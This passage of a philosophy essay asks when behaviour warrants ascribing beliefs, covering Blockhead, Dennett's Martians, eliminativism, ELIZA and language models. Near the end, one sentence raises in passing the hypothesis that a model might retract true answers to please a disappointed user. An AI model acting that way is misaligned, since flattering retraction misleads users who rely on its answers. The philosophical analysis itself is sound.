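This works only if the judge chooses the questions freely. If he keeps to topics the programmers prepared for, the conversation may impress an audience but is hardly evidence that the machine isn't using a small table. Shieber's argument also applies only to machines that rely entirely on memorised replies. Block suggests that a machine with a smaller table and some clever tricks might do as well as many people, who get bored and stop listening during long tests. Shieber claims that Block's argument gives no practical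 reason to doubt that every machine that passes is intelligent, but he doesn't claim to have shown that they all are.

### Why Blockhead has no thoughts

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson first argue that, if such a table could exist, the problem with Blockhead would not be that its behaviour was fixed in advance. If determinism is true, everything anyone does was fixed in advance, and adding some random events to a person's brain would hardly make her more rational.

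Their own answer concerns how a thinker's earlier states cause her later ones. Suppose the woman with the umbrella hears at breakfast that it will rain. This changes something in her that affects what she does at noon in all sorts of circumstances. If she is at home, she takes in the washing. If she is in town, she buys an umbrella, and if a friend rings, she tells him to cancel a picnic. What she would do at noon depends on what she has learned and thought about since she woke up.

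Blockhead's responses at noon were already stored on its chip before breakfast. Hearing the forecast only determines which part of the table it searches next. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by sending the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The first recipe determines which sauce the cook makes, but has no effect on the contents of the sauce recipe. They point out that even a sundial has more of the right kind of causal history than Blockhead, because its state on Monday is a major cause of its ability to tell the time on Tuesday.

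They think this explanation protects commonsense functionalism. Everyday psychology already includes the idea that people's beliefs develop out of their earlier beliefs and experiences. Blockhead's states don't develop this way, so they don't fill the roles that everyday psychology assigns to beliefs. Input-output functionalism has no such requirement, so it can't exclude Blockhead.

### Turning a thinking program into a table

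McDermott denies that the difference between a table and a thinker is so clear. He assumes, as much of cognitive science does, that a computer program could in principle have beliefs and desires. Such a program could think like Aunt Bertha. It would read a message, work out a reply using what it knows, update its knowledge and wait for the next message.

Programmers often rewrite programs to make them faster without changing what they do. Here, a programmer could replace the instruction to read the first message with a separate branch for each message the judge might type. The message on each branch is now fixed, so a computer can work out the reply and the updated knowledge before the judge arrives. The programmer then does the same for the second message, the third and so on until the hour is filled. The program is now a lookup table made of instructions like "if the judge has typed this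 and then that, print this reply", so it no longer contains a store of knowledge.

The behaviour was the same at every step, and McDermott can find no plausible point at which the program stopped being intelligent. He concludes that if the original program had mental states, so does the table. He thinks people conclude the opposite because they picture a person looking things up and assume the machine understands no more than that person would.

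One could reply that many small changes can add up to a big one. A man who loses one hair at a time eventually goes bald, even if nobody can say which hair made him so. Each rewriting also preserves only the program's outward behaviour, and the dispute is about whether that is enough to preserve its thoughts.

Another reply uses one of McDermott's own arguments, which rules out any table that people wrote by acting out the conversations. If an actor answered the judge live, nobody would credit the machine with the actor's thoughts. The same would be true if a large group of actors stayed one turn ahead by preparing replies to every possible next message. McDermott sees no reason why it should matter if they were two turns ahead, or fifty. A table that actors wrote therefore only transmits their thoughts after a delay.

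But the computer that turns the Aunt Bertha program into a table also has to work out in advance what she would say to every possible message, and it does this by running the same steps the program would run in a live conversation. If those steps amount to thinking, the thinking happened while the computer made the table, and the table is a record of it. McDermott calls this rewriting mindless and doesn't treat it like the actors' work, but it is hard to see how the two differ.

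His argument still shows that no sharp line separates tables from other programs. If the programmer stops early, the result is a machine that looks up its first few replies and works out the rest. Any condition that excludes tables should also work for machines like this.

### Conditions that might exclude the table

As the simplest condition, a theorist could say that a system with the right dispositions has beliefs unless it produces its behaviour by looking up ready-made responses. Block avoids saying what kind of processing thought requires. He compares his approach to refuting a definition of life that implies that paper clips are alive. You can see that such a definition must be wrong even if you have no better one.

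A ban on lookup tables is cautious, but it doesn't explain why tables are a problem. It also can't apply to every use of a table, because people use memorised answers too, as a child does when she says that seven eights are 56. Dennett suggested a more principled requirement, that a system avoid an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources it needs. Block replied that this requirement was ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until after the test, some version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because our brains may also use methods that would become unmanageable on long enough tasks.

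Block also described a machine that, without a table, predicts what you would do by calculating how every particle in your body will move, then makes a robot do it. He suggested that this machine would not be intelligent either. If he is right, banning tables is not enough, and the theorist will have to add another ban for each new example. But it is much less obvious that this machine has no thoughts than that the table machine has none. Block also doubted that a machine working from a description of your neurons would think, and he later told Shieber that this part of the paper went too far.

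A second condition, which follows from Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's diagnosis, is that the system must store and reuse information. In McDermott's example, a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An ordinary program would store the name in one place and use it whenever necessary. The table has a separate branch for every name, and "Pradeep" appears repeatedly in the replies on the Pradeep branch.

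The machine's current position in the tree depends on everything the judge has said, so someone could object that the table does store the name. Storing that position would take less than 8 kilobytes, even in McDermott's enormous tree. But the table still differs from an ordinary program in what happens when somebody changes the name. If an engineer changed the name stored in an ordinary program to Fred, the program would get the name wrong in every later reply that used it. If she changed the name in one entry of the table, the machine would get it wrong only in that reply. A person who mishears a name is like the ordinary program, since she makes the same mistake each time she uses it.

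A third condition is more demanding. In 1981 the Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans described a language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald" and "is happy", which combine to make 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned each sentence separately. Another might have 20 inner states, one for each name and predicate, and understand each sentence by combining two of them. Both would understand the same sentences, but they would differ in how they learned and forgot them. If the second speaker lost the state for "Harry", she would stop understanding all ten sentences about Harry at once, whereas the first speaker could lose them one by one.

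Evans also thought that a person who can think that Harry is bald and that John is happy must be able to think that Harry is happy. Martin Davies developed these ideas into the requirement that, when several of a person's thoughts involve the same concept, the same inner state must help cause the inferences she draws from all of them. For example, the same state should be at work when she infers from Harry's baldness that he has no hair and when she makes the same inference about John. Block's machine fails this requirement because its entries for Harry and John are unconnected.

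### What each condition could cost

In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, Davies argues for a language of thought from our everyday view of thoughts, concepts and inference. If each concept has its own inner state, and these states combine to form thoughts, they work much as words do in sentences. But he finds that this everyday view conflicts with connectionism, which models the mind using networks of simple, neuron-like units. In many of these networks, information about Harry and about baldness, for example, is spread across the same connections, and no separate part stands for either. If human brains turned out to work like this, his argument would seem to imply that people don't have thoughts as we ordinarily understand them.

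| What has to be true of the inside | Does Block's machine qualify? | What discovery would disqualify people? |
|---|---|---|
| The causes of behaviour are mostly internal | Yes | Something outside people chooses their movements |
| It doesn't look up ready-made responses to everything | No | Brains store a response to every possible history |
| It stores information and reuses it in many responses | No | Nothing people learn affects more than one response |
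| Thoughts that share a concept share an inner cause | No | Brains have no common cause for such thoughts |

The first two discoveries in the table would be astonishing, and physics rules out the second. The third would contradict much of what we know about memory, since people who learn one fact can use it in many ways. The fourth is a real possibility. A theorist who also required full representationalism, with sentence-like structures in the head, would be taking at least as great a risk.

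Davies's requirement also seems too strict for networks. It could class a network with no separate state for each concept with lookup tables, although the two are very different. When a network learns something about Harry, the change in its connections can affect how it responds to many other sentences, whereas adding an entry to a table leaves the other entries unchanged.

A strong requirement has another strange consequence, which Davies himself has discussed. Suppose philosophy could show that thinking requires a language of thought. Since each of us knows that we think, we could then discover an important fact about our brains without examining them. Most people would find it more reasonable to doubt the requirement than to accept this consequence.

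Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, takes the opposite view to Davies. She argues that everyday psychology places no substantive constraints on how our minds work inside, so the success of connectionism would not threaten it. On this view, surprising findings in neuroscience would not undermine the claim that people have beliefs. But if there were no constraints at all, it would be hard to explain why Blockhead has no beliefs.

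Requiring a believer to store and reuse information is a good compromise. It excludes the complete table, allows aliens and neural networks to have beliefs, and makes it very unlikely that brain research would show that people have none. It also handles McDermott's half-converted programs, which reuse information in only some of their replies. But it is only a necessary condition. A calculator with a memory button stores a number and reuses it in many sums, so a theorist still has to say what else a believer needs.

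Block admits that he isn't sure what we should say if people turned out to be lookup tables too. Perhaps the word "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, in which case he would have to accept that his machine was intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. The atheist would have to agree that God existed, but this gives him no reason to believe it now.

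## Martian scientists who predict us by physics alone

The way the marionette and the table machine produce their behaviour makes us doubt that they have beliefs. The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different worry, which applies to people with ordinary brains. As Dennett retells it, beings of vastly superior intelligence arrive from Mars. They watch us without controlling anyone, and they can follow every particle in our bodies and surroundings and calculate what it will do next. Where we see brokers and bids on Wall Street, they see swarms of subatomic particles. They can predict days in advance what ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to suppose that anybody thinks or wants anything.

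Dennett calls the Martians' method the physical stance. People usually rely on two easier methods. In the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can use this stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

The Martians pose a problem for anyone who justifies ascribing beliefs by its usefulness. Someone who knows little about machines may find it useful to say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, but an engineer who understands the switch doesn't need to. The Martians, who can predict us by physics alone, may likewise have no need to ascribe beliefs to us. If we are entitled to ascribe beliefs only because we find it useful, the Martians seem entitled to say that we have none. Whether we have beliefs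 would then depend on who is trying to predict us.

### A bottle of wine

Dennett imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human to show that the Martians would be missing something. Both are watching when the telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. They learn from her side of the conversation that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle of alcoholic fluid in a paper bag.

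The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a huge number of events that the human knows nothing about. For example, five miles from the house, the car slows at a junction and so avoids another car, whose path the Martian had to plot over hundreds of metres. The Martian can't understand how the human knew that the person who got out to buy the bottle would get back in.

Dennett admits that the story has a serious flaw. By competing with the human, the Martian already treats its opponent as someone who believes a prediction and wants to win. If it recognises beliefs and desires in one human, it could hardly miss them in Mrs Gardner. Dennett suggests that the human could avoid this problem by learning Martian and competing in disguise. An audience member in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could also calculate what its opponent was going to say, and so would not be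 surprised to hear it. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism with so little information about the car had produced a true sentence about it.

A Martian with perfect physics might soon explain how the human made one correct prediction. It could trace the sound of the call to the human's ears, and both the call and the drive home to earlier events in the caller's brain. But the prediction would also have come true if roadworks had closed the usual route or the first shop had run out of wine, because the caller would have taken another route or tried a second shop. The Martian could calculate each of these alternatives separately. To explain why the human can ignore the differences between them, it would have to notice that the guest and the wine arrive in every case because the caller wants them to, or find some description of its own that groups the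 same cases together.

Dennett also argues that the Martians must already have the idea of belief, because if they observe, theorise and communicate, they have to think of themselves as having beliefs and desires, even if they fail to recognise ours.

### Patterns that a perfect physicist could miss

Dennett also describes a stockbroker who orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate. But he could have dialled with his other hand, or a colleague could have placed the order, and the market would have responded in much the same way. A Martian who doesn't see this doesn't fully understand the market. Similarly, understanding a petrol engine requires realising that many different spark plugs would work in the same socket.

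In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern like this as real, and not just a convenient way of talking, if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find it. He based this test on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one that nobody could describe more briefly than by writing it all out. Dennett illustrates the test with pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. A computer program printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots along each row, which made five black bars, and added random errors. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, but it is shorter to say that the picture shows five bars and then list the exceptions.

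The saving depends on the number of errors. It takes 10 bits to specify one dot out of 900, so listing nine wrong dots takes 90 bits. One of Dennett's pictures has 25 per cent noise. If this means that 225 dots are the wrong colour, listing them one by one would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to send the whole picture. But there are about 2^725 ways to choose 225 dots out of 900, so if the sender and receiver had agreed on a numbering of these combinations, about 725 bits would identify the right one. With a short description of the bars added, the total is still less than 900, so the bars are a real pattern. In Dennett's noisiest picture, mentioning the bars saves nothing, because there are too many exceptions.

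His next example is closer to the Martians' situation. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of squares, each either on or off. At every tick, each square updates according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the square stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it turns on or stays on. Otherwise it turns off or stays off. Nothing in the grid is hidden, and anyone who applies this rule can predict all of it perfectly.

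Some groups of squares, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. In principle, gliders and other groups could be combined into a working computer that plays chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would cover about 10 trillion squares and need a screen 3 kilometres wide. Someone who knew only the rule could predict the next move without noticing the chess, but would have to calculate trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who realised that the grid was playing chess could just work out the best move for white. This takes very little work but is less reliable, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

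This shows that perfect physical prediction doesn't rule out a higher-level pattern. It is less clear that the grid wants to win, and the same was true of AlphaGo's network. Dennett thinks it is beyond serious doubt that human behaviour has the pattern we describe with beliefs and desires. He thinks it is plausible but unproven that a matching pattern of sentence-like structures in the brain produces it. The Martians' success gives no reason to doubt either claim. They could predict a brain with sentence-like structures just as easily as one without them.

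### Churchland's case for a better theory

The Martians have no rival theory of human psychology. Paul Churchland thinks scientists on Earth may eventually have one, and that it could show that nobody has ever had beliefs or desires. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he argues that everyday psychology is an empirical theory with rough laws, such as that anyone who fears that something is true wants it not to be true. He accepts that people use this theory to predict one another remarkably well, but thinks its overall record is bad.

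Everyday psychology tells us very little about mental illness, sleep, memory or how someone catches a ball on the run. It also struggles to explain how babies learn. If learning means storing and manipulating beliefs, everyday psychology can't explain how babies learn to do that. According to Churchland, the theory has hardly improved since Sophocles, and people apply it to much less than they used to. For example, they no longer say the wind blows because it is angry. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together better and better, but beliefs and desires have no clear place among them. Churchland compares everyday psychology to alchemy at the time when modern chemistry was taking shape.

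Churchland also imagines what might replace everyday psychology. Neuroscientists might describe a person's state as a solid shape in a space of four or five dimensions, and treat the sentences she agrees with as one-dimensional projections of it. More radically, people might link their brains by radio and stop using language. Churchland allows speech 500 bits per second. The cable joining the two halves of a brain has about 200 million fibres, so it would carry 400,000 times as much information as speech even if each fibre carried only one bit per second. People linked this way might understand each other as well as the two halves of a brain do, without ascribing beliefs.

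These stories make a replacement easier to imagine, but not more likely. Churchland himself says that the failures he lists don't yet show that everyday psychology is false. Some may not be failures, since a theory of why people carry umbrellas doesn't have to explain why they sleep.

A common objection to eliminativism is that it refutes itself, because if there were no beliefs, nobody could believe it or mean anything by stating it. Churchland compares this to a seventeenth-century argument that one can't deny vital spirit exists, because anyone without it would be dead. That argument assumes the theory in dispute, and he thinks the objection does the same. If someone saw an X-ray showing only a receiver in her head, he would therefore say that she might need a new account of what it is to accept the surgeon's report, but that this need wouldn't prove she had beliefs.

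Dennett thinks Churchland is only relying on a hunch. Neuroscientists will no doubt be able to predict some of what everyday psychology treats as noise. But the more closely their theory tracks individual neurons, the more it will resemble the full list of 900 dots. To predict that someone will duck when you throw a brick at him, you don't need to trace the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his eyes to his muscles. Dennett therefore expects people to keep using everyday psychology even if neuroscientists find something more accurate.

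### Molecules and temperature

But a theory can be convenient and false. Jackson and Pettit's answer to the Martians doesn't depend on convenience. Someone who tracked every molecule in a gas could predict its behaviour better than someone who knew only its temperature, but this would not show that the gas had no temperature.

For example, a physicist can predict that heating the air in a sealed flask from 20°C to 313°C will double its pressure, because this doubles its temperature measured from absolute zero. A Martian who followed every molecule, more than 10^22 in a litre of air, would predict the same rise and every tiny fluctuation along the way, without needing to mention temperature. The air would still have a temperature, because temperature depends on the average energy of the moving molecules. Countless arrangements of the molecules would give the same temperature, just as countless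 movements of the broker's fingers would place the same order.

A better theory can make an older description unnecessary, as in this example, or it can show that the description was false. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by saying that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. The theory of oxygen contradicted this, since on that theory burning things combine with something from the air. The Martians' physics would count against beliefs in this way only if it implied that nothing in us does what beliefs are supposed to do in everyday psychology. Their ability to predict us without mentioning beliefs doesn't imply that.

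Churchland distrusts defences like this because someone could have defended alchemy in the same way. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and able to melt. Faced with modern chemistry, an alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" just means being in some state that makes a thing shine and melt. Alchemy would then have been basically right, whatever chemists discovered about atoms. Churchland suspects that philosophers who define beliefs by their causal roles are protecting everyday psychology with the same trick.

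The trick robs alchemy of most of its interest, however. If the claim is only that shiny metals have something in them that makes them shine, it is true but gives nobody any idea how to make gold. Everyday psychology keeps its successful predictions when beliefs are defined by their roles, because the roles of belief and desire are much richer. They imply, for instance, that the colleague who cycled to the relocated meeting would have gone somewhere else if someone had told her on Wednesday that it had moved again.

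Churchland can still say that beliefs may turn out to be more like phlogiston than like temperature. Physicists can explain how temperature depends on the motion of molecules, but nobody has explained in comparable detail how beliefs depend on neurons. The gas example therefore defeats the argument from the Martians' superior predictions, but it doesn't show that neuroscientists will find states that fill the roles of belief. Jackson and Pettit's evidence that they will is the success of everyday predictions. Churchland thinks folk psychology's failures elsewhere outweigh that success.

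### When a simple mechanism wins

Some mechanistic explanations give us a reason to withdraw an ascription. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by searching for keywords in what the user typed and applying a stored rule to produce a reply. A rule for "I am" could turn "I am unhappy" into "How long have you been unhappy?" The user might think that ELIZA believed she was unhappy and wanted to know more. But if she typed "I am the person who rang yesterday", the same rule would produce "How long have you been the person who rang yesterday?" Anyone who knew the rule could predict this question, which a sympathetic listener would not ask.

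Lederman and Mahowald use ELIZA to show that interpretationists don't have to accept every ascription that people find natural. The program might convince someone for an hour that it had beliefs, desires and intentions, but its simple rules explain its behaviour, including its mistakes, more accurately and in more circumstances than those attitudes do. The rules are also easy to apply, unlike atomic physics when we use it to predict people. The rules show that ELIZA's behaviour largely lacks the pattern we would expect from a listener with beliefs, whereas the motion of molecules explains why a gas has its temperature.

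Lederman and Mahowald call ELIZA a lookup table, but unlike Block's table, ELIZA has a small set of rules and reuses the user's own words, so it soon makes mistakes. Block's table never makes that kind of mistake, so an interpretationist can't dismiss it for the same reason.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the British philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a general condition for when a mechanistic explanation should replace one by beliefs and desires. His simplest example is a thermostat that keeps a room at about 68°F. We can explain all its behaviour by saying that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. Bennett thinks that we should then reject as false the explanation that it wants the room at 68 degrees and does what it thinks will achieve this. On his "unity condition", a system has a goal only if the goal unites a range of behaviour that no single mechanism explains.

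A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue seems to want the fly. Suppose we discover that one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's movement. Bennett expects thoughtful people to say "Oh, so that's all it was!" Another animal may get food by running, digging, climbing or keeping still, in response to many kinds of sights, sounds and smells. Chemists might explain each episode in more depth, but they would find nothing that all the episodes share and the rest of the animal's behaviour lacks. The episodes belong together because each time the animal had evidence that something it could do would get it food, and did it.

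This also explains why the Martians' physics doesn't count as a single mechanism. It covers everything the coffee drinker does to get coffee, but also her sneezes and falling apples, so it doesn't pick out what her attempts to get coffee have in common. Pfungst's explanation of Clever Hans did identify a single mechanism, because it linked one kind of sight, a rising head, to one kind of response. By Bennett's condition, we shouldn't explain Hans's performance by knowledge of arithmetic, and perhaps not even by an expectation about carrots.

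Davidson took the condition to mean that an animal could lose its goals because we learned something about it. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether we know about it, so finding one would show that we had been wrong all along. Peacocke objected that the condition would deny goals to any creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett answered that such a creature could still qualify if it responded to many different signs of flies. If it made one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he saw no strong reason to credit it with thoughts.

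Bennett's condition can also help us choose between two ascriptions. A monkey that gives a leopard alarm call may want the other monkeys to climb trees, or it may want them to believe a leopard is nearby. If it calls only when the others could escape by climbing, the first, simpler desire is enough to explain the calls. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that we would have better evidence for the second desire if the monkey also called when the others could use the information differently, for instance by staying in the trees if they were already there. No single response would then fit all the calls, but they would all help the others behave appropriately with a leopard nearby.

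The unity condition is a matter of degree, and Bennett accepts that ascribing a goal is sometimes permissible but not very good. The condition also does not exclude Blockhead, which does as many different things to stay dry as Jones does, with no single kind of stimulus triggering them all. Looking things up is not a single mechanism in Bennett's sense, because he means a rule that links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement. The condition only excludes creatures whose behaviour is too simple, so it cannot exclude a creature because its complicated behaviour has the wrong sort of cause.

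### Whether having beliefs depends on who is watching

The Martians are still a problem for interpretationists who use Lederman and Mahowald's three tests, because how tractable an explanation is depends on who is making the predictions. For the Martians, physics would be easy to use, as well as more accurate and more powerful than beliefs and desires. It might then explain the coffee drinker's behaviour better for them, in which case she would have beliefs for us but not for the Martians.

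Dennett calls it intolerable to say that something is a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He argues that we can choose whether to treat something as a rational agent, but that whether doing so would predict its behaviour is an objective fact. The Martians could predict what the coffee drinker will do by ascribing beliefs to her, even if they never do so.

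The test in *Real Patterns* makes this reply more precise. Whether a description takes fewer than 900 bits doesn't depend on how fast the reader can calculate. However, the test is too easy to pass to settle who has beliefs. A lectern that never moves also passes, because we can describe its behaviour very briefly. An interpretationist therefore has to explain why a description in terms of beliefs and desires captures something about the coffee drinker that simpler descriptions miss, and Bennett's condition is one way to do this.

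Bennett agrees with much of Dennett's view but thinks he should stop talking about stances. The word suggests that we can ascribe beliefs to anything whenever we like, which makes Dennett sound less of a realist than he is. Bennett would rather say outright that some facts about behaviour justify an ascription and others rule it out. Whether one mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, for example, doesn't depend on whether the observer is an engineer, a householder or a Martian. Bennett finds signs that Dennett already accepts something like this, such as his remark that confirming a very simple mechanical explanation does count against a fancier one.

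Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a passage in which Dennett sketches what he sees as an emerging consensus that beliefs and desires don't strictly exist, but that talk of them is "practically indispensable". If this talk is justified only because it is indispensable, the Martians are a serious problem, because they can predict us without it. Dennett needs to claim that they would be missing an objective pattern, and it is hard to see how he could also claim that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs.

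*Really Real Patterns* (2022) also says it is unclear how realist Dennett's account is, and proposes a more demanding test. A system really has a pattern if a short computer program could work out the interpretation that finds the pattern in it. This could exclude an interpretation that needs a new rule for every observation, since all those rules would make the program long. A translation from squares to chess moves that works in game after game would need a much shorter program.

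Even so, Dennett accepts that observers have some choice in how they interpret behaviour. He imagines that Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the years and allow for some mistakes. But they sometimes disagree, perhaps about whether she will order steak or lobster, or even whether she will take her own life. Each is right on some of these occasions, and neither can find a pattern in his mistakes that would improve his interpretation. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

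Davidson compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the disagreement seem too harmless, because the two scales never lead to different predictions about the weather. John McCarthy suggested a reason to expect that some questions have no answer. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he wrote that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that philosophers unfairly destroy them by demanding definitions that work in every possible state of the world.

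The Martians can't use Ella's case to show that she has no beliefs. Brown and Jones disagree about some of what she believes and wants, but each has found a pattern that lets him predict her far better than chance. A Martian who predicts her by physics does so without considering what she believes, so it hasn't found a third interpretation on which she believes nothing.

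## Language models: much behaviour and a partly understood mechanism

Researchers can follow a language model's workings almost as closely as Nozick's Martians could follow a stockbroker's. Anyone who has the model's files can read every number in it and repeat every step by which it produces a sentence, but nobody can yet say in general which of those numbers, if any, function as beliefs or desires. Researchers have to find this out by investigation, whereas philosophers stipulated what was inside the marionette and the table machine.

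Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a language model works. It turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation. In each layer, the model updates a word's list with information from earlier words, so the list for "sat" may come to reflect that a cat sat. The model uses the final list to calculate a probability for every word that could come next. A program then picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. During training, the developer adjusts the model's stored numbers, called weights, until it predicts human writing well, and then adjusts them further so that it gives answers people rate highly. After that the weights stay fixed, and a conversation changes only the activations, which are the temporary numbers the model calculates from the text so far.

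### The case from behaviour

Lederman and Mahowald first defend bibliotechnism, a view on which language models have no attitudes and, like a library or a photocopier, only pass on what people have written. If a photocopier copies the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the copy is about Shakespeare only because the original was. Models often write sentences that nobody has written before, but this alone doesn't refute the view. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another from its stock, producing "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, and it gets its meaning from the human sentences and names that went into it.

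New names are harder for a bibliotechnist to explain. Suppose a model writes a small program for a user, calls it "Tidewick" and then discusses how to improve Tidewick. No human author ever used that name for that program, so the model can't have inherited its reference. An intention to name the program would explain the reference, and interpretationists can say the model had that intention if this explains its behaviour well. A bibliotechnist could answer that the user supplies the reference by taking "Tidewick" to mean the program on the screen. That answer works less well when nobody is reading, as when a model names a file at one step of a long task and opens it at the next.

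Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They don't claim that models are conscious or intelligent, and they stress that interpretationists can ascribe attitudes to very simple creatures.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from what anyone can observe, such as ChatGPT understanding a question about the capital of France. They argue that because it can answer questions and make suggestions, it has beliefs and desires. They reject the popular argument that a model is just a word predictor because it predicts the next word, which they compare to inferring that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player. They also reject the popular argument that a model which makes strange mistakes can't have a mind. They reply that children make things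 up and give irrelevant answers, yet nobody doubts that they have minds, and that aliens with perfect memories would be equally unfair if they dismissed us because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

These replies remove some bad reasons for denying that models have attitudes, but it is less clear that observation can establish that they do. Visitors to von Osten's courtyard would have said they observed a horse answering questions, and Pfungst's experiments showed that they were wrong. The case for ChatGPT is much stronger than the case for Hans, since ChatGPT can answer when nobody present knows the answer. But people can still be wrong when they describe what they observe in mental terms. Mistakes can also be good evidence against an ascription when a rival explanation predicts them, as when ELIZA's odd questions could be predicted from its rules.

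### Probes and what they miss

Goldstein and Levinstein look for inner representations and dispositions to act, which most theories of belief and desire require. Some of their best evidence of representations comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained a simpler program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves. When the experimenters left all the games with one particular opening move out of the training, the model played those games just as well as the others.

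Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world, but they leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. Coding agents, models that write, run and correct programs over many steps, make plans and revise them when something fails. Such an agent can naturally be described as wanting to give the user a working program, although the user sets that goal and a new session usually starts with no memory of the last. Small changes in a request's wording can also lead to very different behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the ascription.

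They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another has no interest in it. Or perhaps all the different answers serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The second reply needs independent support, or it will explain away every inconsistency, just as stubbornness explained away Hans's mistakes. It would gain some support if, for example, it correctly predicted which true answers a model would take back when the user sounded disappointed.

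Because researchers have "perfect internal access" to models, Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier for representationalists. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are less hopeful. A probe tests only for what its makers trained it to find. In the Othello research, results depended heavily on whether researchers labelled the squares by colour or by whose turn it was. Other researchers have trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, using examples such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". One early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later probes did better, but a probe that sorts every example correctly may still be detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as what experts widely believe.

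Friedman and Duede mainly worry that a probe can't show whether a model believes something or merely accepts it for the task at hand, as a lawyer accepts her client's innocence in court. Either state would affect what the model writes. To tell them apart, an investigator has to change the stakes and the evidence and see what the model does. They therefore propose testing behaviour across many realistic settings, with probes used alongside. Internal access could still help a great deal, since researchers can read a model's activations while they vary its situation, which nobody could do with Hans.

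### Belief with an asterisk

On Schwitzgebel's own account, nobody can say whether a model fully believes anything without knowing whether it is conscious, and he expects experts to disagree about that for a long time. Meanwhile people need a way to talk about what models will do. His term "belief*" covers the behavioural part of belief and leaves experience out. Roughly, a language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if:

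- it consistently says so when someone asks
- it often says so when this bears on some other question
- it rarely denies it, claims not to know, or denies something that obviously follows from it
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it and its other beliefs*
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives evidence to the contrary.

Schwitzgebel thought in March 2025 that models met these conditions for familiar facts like this one, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, its reply began by answering iron and ended by answering cobalt. He also tried ChatGPT 4.5. Both models are old now, but the conditions apply equally well to their successors. For Schwitzgebel, an ascription only has to be good enough for its purpose, so he doesn't look for a sharp line between belief* and "wobbly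 responding". If someone secretly moves the pills while a nursing robot is away and the robot returns to the old drawer, its colleagues will find it useful to say that the robot thinks the pills are there.

David Chalmers has proposed a similar term, "quasi-belief", for what a system has when we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. People who disagree about whether models have minds can use either term to agree on what a model will do.

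The problem of stability is sharper for preferences than for facts. When Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes refused to choose unless he pressed it. Asking many times and changing the order of the options would show whether the answers reflected a preference. If a model picks waffles 80 times out of 100 when the question mentions them first and 60 times out of 100 when it mentions them second, it leans towards waffles, with some bias towards whichever option comes first. If it picks waffles 80 times when they come first and only 20 times when they come second, it has no preference between the foods and tends to choose the first option.

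A model's answers can change without showing instability. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study in which models played the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the second role. People who have played that role may become more generous too, and we don't conclude that they had no preferences. A change counts against an ascription when the model has learned nothing that would give a believer a reason to change.

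### The sceptic's best reply

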